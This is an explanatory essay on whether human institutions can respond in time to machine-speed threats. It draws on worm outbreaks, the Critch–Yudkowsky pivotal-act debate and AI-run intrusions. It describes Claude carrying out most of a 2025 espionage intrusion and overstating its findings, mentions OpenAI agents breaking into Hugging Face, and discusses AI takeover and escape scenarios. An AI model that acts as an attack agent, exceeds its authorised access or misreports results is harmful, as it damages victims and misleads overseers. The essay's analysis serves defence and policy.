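# Machine-speed threats and the response times of police, courts and militaries

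## Can human institutions act before the harm is done?

In most countries the law reserves force for a few institutions. Police usually need a judge's warrant to break down a door, and soldiers usually need an order from someone senior to shoot down an aircraft. Between states, the fifteen-member United Nations Security Council can authorise a war by vote. All of these decisions take time because people have to read, telephone, argue and sign. Automated attacks can move much faster. In January 2003 the Slammer worm, malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, infected most vulnerable computers within about ten minutes of its release.

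The gap between the speed of these threats and the speed of human institutions matters for one proposal about defensive AI. Under the proposal, an AI system watches for threats such as an intrusion, a worm, or another AI system that has escaped its owner's control. When it finds one, it uses no force itself but reports to the police, a court or the armed forces, where people decide on and carry out any response. This keeps someone whom others can question, overrule or sue responsible for every break-in and every shot. It also means that a false alarm wastes an official's time instead of destroying a stranger's data centre. The standing objection is that whatever was under threat may already be lost by the time the officials have finished.

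### Who wants force kept in human hands

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against a plan that had some following among people worried about human extinction. Under the plan, the first laboratory to build a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities) would use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. Critch accepts that AGI could kill everyone and that some rival would probably build an unsafe one if the world let it, but doesn't think the plan follows, because the laboratory need not do everything itself. Well before it has built AGI, it can show alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who can help to regulate. Critch adds that even intending to attack rivals does damage, because it frightens them into racing.

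The same essay endorses building devices that could quickly destroy computer hardware in an emergency, for instance with electromagnetic pulses, as long as AGI developers are not the ones planning to build them. A sequel, Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), imagines several states and companies each installing part of a network of such emitters. This resembles the proposal above, but Critch's concern is who builds and holds the means of force. The imagined network would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI, and Critch does not include a judge to review the alarm before the pulse is fired. Someone could fully agree with Critch about sharing power among institutions and still let the emitters fire automatically, based on a human decision made years earlier, when they were installed.

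Critch's main opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who holds that no mild measure would suffice. His example of a sufficient measure is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. In a comment under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence countries would face if they refused. Under the earlier essay, one reader complained that saying the job belongs to the UN doesn't help someone who cannot get the UN to care. Another wondered whether governments are as slow as the critics assume.

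In Yudkowsky's scenario, a rival laboratory destroys the world six months or a year after the safe laboratory succeeds. Courts and armies can do a good deal in six months. The pessimists doubt that anyone would give the order to act at all, which is a different objection from slowness and perhaps a more serious one.

The speed objection requires a faster threat. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, Otto and SammyDMartin (2025) distinguish a slow takeover, in which an AI system works its way into society's systems before it strikes, from a "blitz" that exploits existing weaknesses before the developer has released the system. They also note that defensive AI has to stay within the law, unlike hostile AI. Defenders would presumably have to wait for warrants, and the delay would do the most harm in a blitz. A slow takeover leaves time for warrants if somebody notices it.

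### Wiener's objection and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* clearly set out the worry that people may act too late, before the machines that now prompt it existed. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The article appeared in *Science* in May 1960 and was based on a lecture in Chicago the previous December.

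Wiener's argument requires only that machines be faster than people at a limited range of tasks, not that they be cleverer. We may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but we may not do so until long after it has finished, when criticism is useless. Wiener compares this to a car hitting a wall before the driver can react to seeing it.

Wiener argues that having the power to stop a machine is not enough, because one must also know when to use it. He compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles and motor nerves may be unable to stand because no signal comes back about where the limbs are. Similarly, if a machine takes in data faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". A police force or army with all the legal powers it could want still cannot respond to an attack it does not know has begun. Even when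 the danger is known, finding a way to stop it may take too long. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

Wiener's remedy, though, fits only people who own the machine. If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interfere, its owner "had better be quite sure" that the purpose put into it is the one really desired. This advice is no help against a worm that a stranger wrote, but it does apply to an automatic defence, and Wiener saw how such a defence might go wrong. A machine trained to fight a nuclear war would have to learn from war games, since nobody could survive enough real wars to supply the experience. If the scoring of the game differed from what the country wanted,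 the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. The historian Sungook Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as the start of a new view of people and machines in that decade.

Arthur Samuel of IBM answered Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written a checkers program that improved with practice, and Wiener had cited such programs as evidence that machines escape their makers' complete control. Wiener said a program needed 10 to 20 hours to outplay its programmer, while Samuel put it at 8 or 10. In the extract given in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel replies that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer laid down. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* presents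 the exchange as industry pushing back against a scare that had reached the newspapers. Samuel (1981) was no less critical when looking back in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a file dated 1981, calling Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation an "almost paranoid obsession" and the fears largely unjustified.

Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will, the speed objection still holds. The Slammer worm had no will, and it carried out its author's instructions faster than anyone could respond. Samuel's point is more useful to a court, which needs a person to hold responsible, because it implies that there is one to look for. But establishing who is behind an attack also takes time, and arresting the person who wrote a worm does not stop the copies already running.

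### Comparing the time available with the time taken

To get further than "too slow", one has to say which part of a response is slow. Two quantities are enough for this.

Time to harm, *H*, runs from the first sign that someone could act on to damage that nobody can undo. Response time, *R*, runs from that same first sign to effective action, and it has four parts:

*R* = detecting + reporting + deciding + acting

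Detecting lasts until a person or system recognises the sign for what it is. Reporting gets the news to people with authority. Deciding is the time they take to give or refuse permission, also called decision latency. Acting is the time it takes to carry out the decision. Relying on human institutions to use force fails when the total response time, *R*, is longer than the time before the harm is done, *H*.

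When a response comes too late, the human decision is to blame only if *R* would have been less than *H* without it. This means the decision must have taken longer than *R* − *H*, the amount by which the response was late.

An invented case shows the difference between a slow warrant and slow detection. A criminal rents a server and uses it to break into a hundred hospitals and scramble their records. Six hours after the first visible sign of the attack, the first hospital's records are beyond recovery. The company that owns the server ignores all messages, so the police need a warrant to access the server remotely and disable it. In one version, an AI system detects the break-in within ten minutes, but a judge takes nine hours to rule on the warrant. In the other, the judge takes just as long, but nobody notices the first sign in the server logs for three days.

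| | Slow warrant | Unread log |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 10 min | 72 h |
| Reporting | 20 min | 20 min |
| Deciding | 9 h | 9 h |
| Acting | 30 min | 30 min |
| Response time (*R*) | 10 h | 81 h 50 min |
| *R* without deciding | 1 h | 72 h 50 min |
| Time to harm (*H*) | 6 h | 6 h |

In the slow warrant case, the response came four hours too late, and the judge accounted for nine hours of the delay. An AI system with the authority to disable the server on its own would have acted in time. In the unread log case, that authority would not have helped, because no target had been identified until the third day was over. Better detection is the only remedy worth discussing there at first.

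The longest step in a response and the step to blame for its lateness may be different. If *H* is an hour, and detecting takes 50 minutes, reporting 2, deciding 15 and acting 3, the response is ten minutes late. Detecting is the longest step, but removing the decision would have made the response on time, and so would cutting the detection time by a third. More than one change can pass the test, because a change only has to be enough on its own. An official may also spend an hour deciding about a threat that was over before the report arrived. Deciding is then the longest step, but removing it would have changed nothing.

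A decision that fails the test can still be necessary. The nine hours allowed a check on whether the alarm was true and the server was the right one. One reader of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suspected that a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile, and pointed out that each false positive would then be a missile launch, possibly into another country. Another reader argued that software able to recognise rogue AI would have to be complex and often updated, which would leave it open to hacking. An attacker who could make such a system raise a false alarm could use its weapons.

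### What a late response can still save

A single value of *H* suits some threats better than others. In Wiener's example of a car hitting a wall, the harm happens all at once, so braking a second later saves nothing. In his example of a bottle factory set to run at maximum output, the harm grows with each bottle, and the owner goes bankrupt because the order to stop should have come six months earlier. Stopping after three months would have been late, but still much better than stopping after six.

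Most harm from computer attacks accumulates over time, like the bottles in the earlier example. Suppose that in the invented case, five hospitals an hour permanently lose their records from the sixth hour on. The slow warrant takes effect at the tenth hour, when twenty hospitals have lost their records and eighty have not. The response failed by the definition used here, but it was still well worth making. In the version with the unread log, all hundred hospitals have lost their records by the twenty-sixth hour, nearly two days before anyone reads the log.

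Delay does more harm when a threat spreads by copying itself, as a computer worm does. Early in an outbreak, the number of infected machines doubles at a roughly steady interval, *d*, so an outbreak that began with *N* machines reaches about *N* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after a time *t*. Each delay of length *d* doubles the damage, until the worm begins to run out of machines to infect. If *d* is a day, a judge who takes an extra hour adds about 3 per cent to the total, but if *d* is a minute, the worm will probably run out of machines within that hour.

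### Force and self-protection

So far, the only remedy considered in the hypothetical case has been to break into the criminal's server. Each hospital can also unplug its own machines as soon as it hears of the danger, without anyone's permission.

Defensive force is action that enters, disables or injures someone else's system, property or person in order to stop a threat. Self-protection is action on one's own systems. Critch makes a similar distinction, defining "forcibly" as violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, though that definition also covers mass media campaigns against a competitor, which disable nothing. Only defensive force needs an institution's permission, because defenders already have authority over their own machines but not over a stranger's. Entering a stranger's machine without permission is a crime in most countries,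 whatever the motive. A warrant or a military order supplies the missing authority. It also protects the stranger, who could be harmed if the defender has picked the wrong target, whereas a hospital that disconnects its own systems over a false alarm mostly inconveniences its own staff and patients.

The proposal therefore restrains defensive AI less than it first appears to. An AI system that may not touch the criminal's server may still warn a hundred hospitals in the same second that it informs the police, and it may disconnect any machine whose owner has put it in charge. When AI agents (language models that run in a loop with tools and take many actions without a person approving each one) belonging to OpenAI got inside the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face didn't need a court's permission to shut down its own machines. A reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* made a related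 suggestion on a larger scale, asking whether a safe AI could protect people by making them harder to hurt, for example with vaccines, while other AI projects continued.

Self-protection has limits. It protects only those who hear the warning and act on it, it leaves the attacker free to try elsewhere, and a hospital that disconnects its network can't care for patients as well. How quickly the same action can be taken may also depend on who takes it. A company that owns a server used by a criminal could turn it off in a minute, because the server is its own property. Police who want to turn it off against the company's wishes ordinarily need a judge's approval first.

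## Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry, worms that spread in minutes or hours

Computer worms are the best-measured threats that move faster than officials can. Researchers recorded some outbreaks almost minute by minute, and a simple equation for a worm's early growth shows how much further it spreads during a given delay. Code Red took most of a day to spread in 2001, Slammer took ten minutes in 2003, and WannaCry spread for about seven hours in 2017 before someone found a way to stop it. The people responding to these outbreaks do not seem to have been waiting for a court or a military to act.

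### Code Red, July 2001

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software through a flaw that the security company eEye made public on 18 June 2001. Microsoft had released a patch by 26 June, according to *Code-Red*, a study by Moore, Shannon and claffy at CAIDA, an internet measurement centre in San Diego. The worm's first version appeared on 12 July and did little harm, because its author had mistakenly made every infected machine work through the same list of supposedly random addresses. New copies therefore mostly probed machines that earlier copies had already tried. Two eEye employees, Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret, received logs of the attacks on 13 July and worked through the night to analyse the program. The worm was set to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and flood the White House website with traffic.

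At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July a second version appeared without the mistake. It infected more than 2,000 machines a minute at its peak and had infected 359,104 by midnight, when it stopped spreading, as its author had programmed it to.

The flood missed its target because the worm's code held one numerical address for the White House site, and the site had moved. Nextgov's *White House foils computer worm* (2001) reported that it had moved to the next address up. Officials told Nextgov only that they had acted on 19 July, and a spokesman would confirm to CBS News only that the White House had taken preventative measures. Ryan Russell (2001), writing on the security mailing list Bugtraq that evening, added that the site's network provider appeared to have blocked the old address. Code Red was a slow threat to the White House because its code revealed the target and the date, and six days passed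 between eEye's night of work and the attack. Nobody had to authorise the change of address, since the White House was protecting its own website.

Other organisations protected themselves more crudely. In *Information Security*, General Accounting Office testimony to Congress, Rhodes (2001) mentioned reports that the Defense Department had briefly shut its public websites. A Treasury agency disconnected itself from the internet. Some internet providers temporarily blocked all web traffic to and from their customers.

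The government's role was to warn people. An FBI-led centre published an advisory about the flaw on 19 June and one about the worm on 19 July. With Microsoft and others, it issued a warning on 29 July and held a news conference the next day, shortly before the worm was due to start spreading again. Wiser (2001), in *Statement for the Record*, told Congress on the FBI's behalf that the campaign seemed to have worked. The evidence is mixed. Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day and found that the number with the patch grew by only about 1.5 per cent a day in late July. The share with the patch jumped from 32 to 64 per cent only after 1 August, when the worm came back and infected about 275,000 machines. Both the publicity and the worm's return may have contributed to the jump.

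Nobody has established who wrote Code Red. Rhodes testified that it was believed to have started at a university in Guangdong, China. Moore and colleagues traced the first version's earliest probes to three machines, in Massachusetts, Atlanta and Guangdong, which they thought the author had broken into. They found nothing to link Chinese hackers to the worm, and CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms* reports no evidence for or against their involvement. British police did arrest a 24-year-old man over a different worm, Leave, on 23 July 2001, exactly a month after the FBI centre's advisory about it. That was fast for an international investigation, but about fifty times as long as Code Red took to spread.

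### Slammer, January 2003

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It used a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, for which Microsoft had released a patch about six months earlier. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. After about three minutes, the copies were sending a combined 55 million probes a second, and congested network links had begun to slow the worm down. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

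Slammer spread faster than Code Red mostly because of how it sent itself. Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for an answer, which limited an infected machine to about 11 probes a second. Slammer was 376 bytes long and fit in a single packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average.

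Slammer had no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic still did damage. The journal article *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and data-entry terminals stopped working at the 911 emergency centre in Bellevue, Washington.

By ordinary standards, network operators responded quickly. Within an hour, many of them were blocking all traffic to port 1434, which Slammer used to enter machines. This relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because the worm had already reached nearly every machine it could. If the harm is the infection itself, the response time, *R*, was around an hour and the time to harm, *H*, was ten minutes at most. The operators were filtering their own networks and needed nobody's permission, so the delay did not come from waiting for a court's approval.

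The operators were lucky that Slammer used port 1434, which carried little legitimate traffic between networks. If it had used the port that carries web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. They were also lucky that Slammer was easy to notice. A worm that stopped sending traffic after ten minutes would have left 75,000 machines under its author's control, and Moore and colleagues thought that just identifying such an attack would take hours or days.

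By the middle of 2003, the researchers had learned very little about the culprit. Much of the code came from a published example, it contained no signature, and nobody could find the first infected machine. No government has since publicly named or charged anyone.

### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

WannaCry combined a worm with ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. It began to spread at about 07:44 UTC on 12 May 2017, through a flaw in the way Windows shares files. Microsoft had released a patch for supported versions of Windows on 14 March. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit the flaw. WannaCry used EternalBlue to reach more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry had disrupted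 at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts in England.

Marcus Hutchins, a young British malware researcher, stopped most of the WannaCry outbreak that afternoon. He noticed that the program tried to contact a long, meaningless domain name that nobody owned, and he registered it for about eleven dollars to monitor infections. He didn't yet know that each copy of WannaCry checked the domain before doing anything else and shut down if it got an answer. The registration took effect at about 15:03 UTC, a little over seven hours into the outbreak. From then on, new copies that could reach the domain neither encrypted files nor spread, though files that were already encrypted stayed that way.

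Copies of WannaCry contacted a server Hutchins controlled and then shut down on their own. He entered nobody's machine, so he used no defensive force and needed no warrant. A court probably couldn't have issued one by mid-afternoon. If someone hostile had already owned the domain, defenders would have needed the registrar's help or a court order to take it over, and the infections would have continued in the meantime.

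NotPetya followed on 27 June and had no such domain to register. Its operators had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, and sent the worm out through the program's updates. NotPetya used EternalBlue too, but it also collected passwords from each infected machine and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could give it access to hundreds that had the patch. It could spread through a company's network in minutes. It looked like ransomware, but paying could not recover the files because the program kept no usable key. The shipping company Maersk had to rebuild about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Researchers found that creating a file with a particular name would protect a machine, but someone had to create it separately on every machine.

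Governments named culprits for both 2017 worms. A British minister blamed North Korea for WannaCry in October 2017, and the United States formally blamed it in December. In September 2018, American prosecutors announced charges against a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for NotPetya within days. Britain and the United States followed in February 2018, and American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

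| | Code Red | Slammer | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch available beforehand | over 3 weeks | about 6 months | 59 days | 105 days |
| Main period of spread | 14 hours | 10 minutes | 7 hours | hours |
| What ended it | the worm's own timer | few machines left to infect | Hutchins's domain | victims disconnecting and rebuilding |
| A government names a culprit | never | never | after 5 months | after 4 days |
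| Public criminal charges | never | never | after 16 months | after 3 years 4 months |

The worms also differed in how much of their damage could be undone. Restarting a machine removed Code Red, although an unpatched machine would be infected again. Even a late response could therefore undo most of the damage. WannaCry and NotPetya permanently destroyed data on any machine without backups within minutes of infection.

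### The equation for a spreading worm

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), borrowed their model from the study of infectious disease. Let *i* be the fraction of vulnerable machines that a worm has infected. Then

*di*/*dt* = *βi*(1 − *i*)

*β* is the contact rate, the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine finds per second at the start. The rate of new infections is proportional to *i*, because infected machines do the probing, and to 1 − *i*, because only the remaining vulnerable machines can be infected. When *i* is tiny, 1 − *i* is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2/*β*, or about 0.69/*β*. As *i* approaches 1, probes mostly find machines that already have the worm, and the curve flattens into an S shape.

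For a worm that picks its targets at random, *β* comes from counting. Internet addresses at the time were 32-bit numbers, so there were 2³², or about 4.3 billion. If *N* of them belong to vulnerable machines, a random probe finds one with probability *N*/2³². An infected machine that sends *r* probes a second therefore has

*β* = *rN*/2³²

For Code Red, the simulations used *r* = 10 and *N* = 360,000. These values give a *β* of about 0.00084 a second, or three machines an hour, and a doubling time of just under 14 minutes.

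The real worm spread more slowly. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted the same curve to the number of probes arriving at one organisation on 19 July. They estimated that each infected machine initially infected 1.8 others an hour, which means the total doubled every 23 minutes. The Slammer researchers give a doubling time of 37 minutes. The 23-minute figure fits the day's events best. If the worm started on a few machines, it would have reached half of its eventual total in six or seven hours at that rate, compared with about four hours if it had doubled every 14 minutes. The fitted curve reaches its midpoint just before 17:00 UTC, about seven hours after the second version appeared. The equation assumes that every infected machine sends probes at the full rate and that every probe of a vulnerable machine succeeds, and presumably neither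 was quite true.

Patching leaves a worm fewer machines to infect and also slows its spread, because *β* is proportional to *N*. When Code Red returned on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of only 0.7 an hour, at which the worm doubled about once an hour. They inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to less than 40 per cent of the July figure. Moore and colleagues found a smaller drop by testing machines directly, but both measurements show that thirteen days of slow human work had made the worm less dangerous.

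### What a three-minute approval costs

Suppose a defender must wait three minutes for approval to enter the infected machines and remove the worm. Three minutes is about the median time that judges in Utah spent reviewing an electronic warrant application.

During those three minutes, a worm that doubles every 14 minutes grows by a factor of 2^(3/14), which means about 16 per cent more infected machines. With Staniford's doubling time of 23 minutes, the increase is below 10 per cent. Most people would probably accept those extra infections in exchange for a check on whether the defender has the right target and a safe method. A nine-hour approval, however, would allow time for 39 doublings at the model's rate, and Code Red would have run out of machines to infect long before the approval came.

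Slammer's infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, which allows about 21 doublings in three minutes. A single infected machine needs only about 16 to reach all of the roughly 75,000 machines the worm could infect. The worm would therefore be close to saturation before the judge had finished reading, even if the application had arrived at the instant of release. Congestion slowed the real worm's last stages, but after three minutes it was already probing at its full rate.

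The 8.5-second doubling time is slightly uncertain. The researchers estimated that each infected machine infected seven others a minute, so 8.5 seconds is roughly the time each machine took to infect one more. At that rate, the equation above gives a doubling time of 6 seconds. With 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, it gives 10 seconds. A three-minute approval would come too late with any of these figures.

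### How quickly a defence would have to react

Network operators can also stop a worm without entering infected machines, by dropping its traffic on routers they own. *Internet Quarantine* examines how fast they would have to act.

Moore and colleagues simulated a worm with Code Red's figures, 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second, and varied the reaction time, which they defined as the time to detect the worm, tell everyone taking part and switch on the blocking. In the terms used here, that covers detecting, reporting and acting, but allows no time for deciding. They ran each setting at least 100 times, because a few lucky early hits put a worm well ahead of the average. After four hours without any defence, the worm had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines on average, but a defender had to plan for 80 per cent to be right 95 times in 100. The study used this 95-in-100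 standard throughout. It counted a defence as fully successful if it held the worm to 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after 24 hours. In slides on the study, CAIDA described 24 hours as a reasonable estimate for a wide-scale human response.

The researchers compared two methods of blocking, at first on the generous assumption that the whole internet took part:

- With address blacklisting, defenders circulate the address of each infected machine, and everyone ignores traffic from it. This contained the worm if the reaction time was under 20 minutes.
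- With content filtering, defenders circulate a pattern that identifies the worm, and everyone drops any traffic that matches. This contained the worm if the reaction time was under two hours.

The 20-minute threshold follows from the equation, in which an infected machine takes 1/*β* seconds on average to find its first victim. For these figures, 1/*β* is just under 20 minutes. If defenders block each machine sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. If they take longer, the outbreak grows, and each new infection needs its own entry on the blacklist. When blacklisting took two hours or more, it protected no machines, and every vulnerable machine was infected within a day. A content filter needs only one pattern to stop every copy, so the worm spreads freely only until the filter is switched on. In two hours it goes through fewer than nine doublings,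 which is not enough to take it from a few machines to 3,600, the 1 per cent mark, even with some luck. Content filtering would fail against a worm that rewrote itself with each copy, since no single pattern would match them all.

The actual Code Red spread more slowly than the simulated one, so responders probably had somewhat more time. Two hours or more is enough for a person to look at the evidence and make a telephone call, but not to write and test a new patch, which the study estimates would take days, or to get people to install it. After Code Red, it took sixteen days for most of the infected machines to get the patch.

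Faster worms shorten these deadlines. To hold a worm sending 100 probes a second to 10 per cent of machines, defenders had to react within 3 minutes by blacklisting or 18 minutes by filtering. At 1,000 probes a second, they had only about two minutes even with filtering. Slammer was close to this last case. In the model, a worm's spread depends only on its probe rate multiplied by the number of vulnerable machines, so Slammer, with 4,000 probes a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, is equivalent to a worm of Code Red's size sending about 830 probes a second. Even if every network in the world had been ready to filter Slammer, operators would have had around two minutes to recognise it and switch the filters on. They actually began filtering at some point within the first hour.

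Moore and colleagues then dropped the study's least realistic assumption, that everyone takes part. They built a map of the internet from a routing table recorded on the day Code Red spread, located 338,652 of the infected machines on it, and worked out which networks the traffic between them would cross. With a two-hour reaction time, filters at the edges of three-quarters of all customer networks still let Code Red infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept the share infected below 5 per cent, since most traffic between networks passes through a few large providers.

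Even filtering by the 100 largest internet providers could not contain faster worms. The filters covered about 99 per cent of the paths between vulnerable machines, but a worm sending 100 probes a second had infected so many machines by the time the filters took effect that it kept spreading through the remaining paths. It reached at least 18 per cent of the vulnerable machines within a day, however fast the providers reacted, even in less than a second.

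### Too fast for a decision, or too fast for any response

"Too fast for humans" can describe two different situations. In one, the response is late only because a human has to decide, as with the slow warrant in the invented hospital case. The worm with 1,000 probes a second is another example, provided that filters are in place everywhere. An automatic system might recognise and block it within two minutes, while one that waited three minutes for approval would fail. The case for letting a machine act without human approval is strong here, and commentators drew that conclusion from Slammer immediately. Princeton CITP's *Spread of the Slammer/Sapphire Worm* argued that only a widely installed, automated shutdown procedure had a chance of stopping a worm like it.

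In the other situation, the response is late even if the decision is instant. When only the 100 largest providers have filters, the worm with 100 probes a second is already too fast in this sense, unless losing 18 per cent of the machines is acceptable. Putting filters on more networks would reduce that loss, but giving the filters more autonomy would not.

The extreme case is a flash worm, whose author compiles a list of vulnerable machines in advance. Each copy of the worm passes parts of the list on to the next. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues estimated that such a worm could infect nearly all its targets in tens of seconds, "so fast that no human-mediated counter-response is possible". They later judged this estimate far too cautious. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulated flash version of Slammer that reached 95 per cent of a million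 machines in 510 milliseconds. *Top speed of flash worms revisited* (Nicol, 2006) points out that this result depends on finding and using machines with very fast connections, including one with a 750-megabit link to start from. Without them the worm would spread more slowly, but even if it took several times as long, there would be little time for a defence, because any warning would have to travel over the same network and would start later than the worm.

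People can still decide what happens in such an attack, but they have to do so before it starts. They could install a patch, close a port, or let a filter act by itself on certain kinds of traffic only. They don't have to make these decisions quickly. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that Slammer used about six months before the worm appeared, and in that time operators could have discussed whether to block port 1434 at the edges of their networks, asked their customers, and blocked it.

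## AI-run attacks, from the 2025 espionage campaign to the laboratory worms of 2026

Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry each repeated an attack that a person had written in advance. Tasks that required judgement, such as finding the valuable records on an unfamiliar network, still needed someone at a keyboard, who had to read, think and sleep. Since 2025, AI agents have been doing much of that work. So far they are much slower than Slammer, but one group can use them against many targets at once, and patching a single flaw does not stop them. Targeted intrusions might become as fast as worms, and police and courts might then respond too late to them as well.

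### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, detected suspicious activity on its service. A group was using Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude run programs, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

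Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities, though it has not said what day it first contacted them. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after detecting the operation. A day later it corrected its account of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

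Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion, for example to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to using them. Anthropic published example timings for two stages:

| Stage | Claude working | Person reviewing and approving |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in and using it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
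| Extracting and sorting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At the midpoint of each range, the human decision took about 5 per cent of the stage's time. The spies therefore lost very little time by keeping people in charge of the important steps. Defenders would also lose little time if their officials answered as quickly, but a nine-hour wait for a judge would have taken longer than either stage.

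The reviews were also necessary because Claude frequently overstated its findings. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic regards the need for someone to check the results as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic needed no warrant to respond because the accounts were on its own service. Detection may have been the longest step, but Anthropic has not said when the campaign began, only that the attackers escaped notice for long enough to launch it. Anthropic could also cut them off only because they had chosen a model that ran on its computers. An attacker can instead download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and use it without an account that could be banned.

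### Breakout times and the time left for patching

Human intruders were already too fast for many companies. The security firm CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine or account to another. Among criminal intruders it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, discusses both figures in *Machine Speed is a lie*, a September 2026 essay on his website, MalwareTech.

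Breaking out does no permanent damage by itself, but it makes the intruder much harder to remove, because defenders may clean the first machine without realising that the intruder has reached a second. Hutchins therefore treats 29 minutes as the time an organisation has to contain an attack after the first alert. Many organisations take far longer, even when their software raises the alarm at once. Analysts check whether the alert is genuine and declare an incident. Other departments then discuss what to do before anyone isolates the machine and changes the stolen passwords. Hutchins says the whole process can take days.

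Deciding and acting take up most of that time, even though no court is involved. An employee may still need a manager's permission to disconnect a machine that other people are using. Faster detection would not help much. Hutchins points out that if isolating the intruder takes 30 minutes, an AI system that recognised the attack within milliseconds would still be too late to stop the average human attacker.

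Defenders also have less time before a break-in than they had with Slammer and WannaCry, whose patches came out months before the attacks. Darktrace, a security company, observed automated attacks on a more recent flaw, React2Shell, within days of its disclosure. Attackers got into one vulnerable cloud machine less than two minutes after it went online, although that mostly reflects how constantly they scan the internet. Jones (2026), also of Darktrace, writes that exploitation often begins before a flaw has an official identifier or anyone has issued advice about it.

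These observations come from one vendor and are not an average. If they are typical, an organisation that takes a month to approve a patch will often be too late.

### The official warnings of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, issued several warnings in quick succession. On 3 November its head, Richard Horne, warned that incidents might see an unprecedented rise in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts at that point could see AI finding many more flaws but had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them.

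Three weeks later the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The two statements may rest on different measurements, but the agency seems to have taken about two months to recognise and announce a rise in attacks that each last hours.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the attacks were faster and cheaper but used no new weaknesses. Its specialists said that AI agents search more exhaustively than human attackers and learn immediately from their failures. An agent might take minutes to find a forgotten key that would once have gone unnoticed for years. The agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future ones may be stealthier. It judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Anthropic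 drew a similar lesson from the 2025 campaign, which stood out more for the software that let Claude link the stages of an attack than for the number of techniques involved.

Much of the speedup the NCSC describes comes before the break-in, while the attacker is looking for a weakness. CrowdStrike measures breakout time from when the intruder gets inside, so its figures would not show that speedup.

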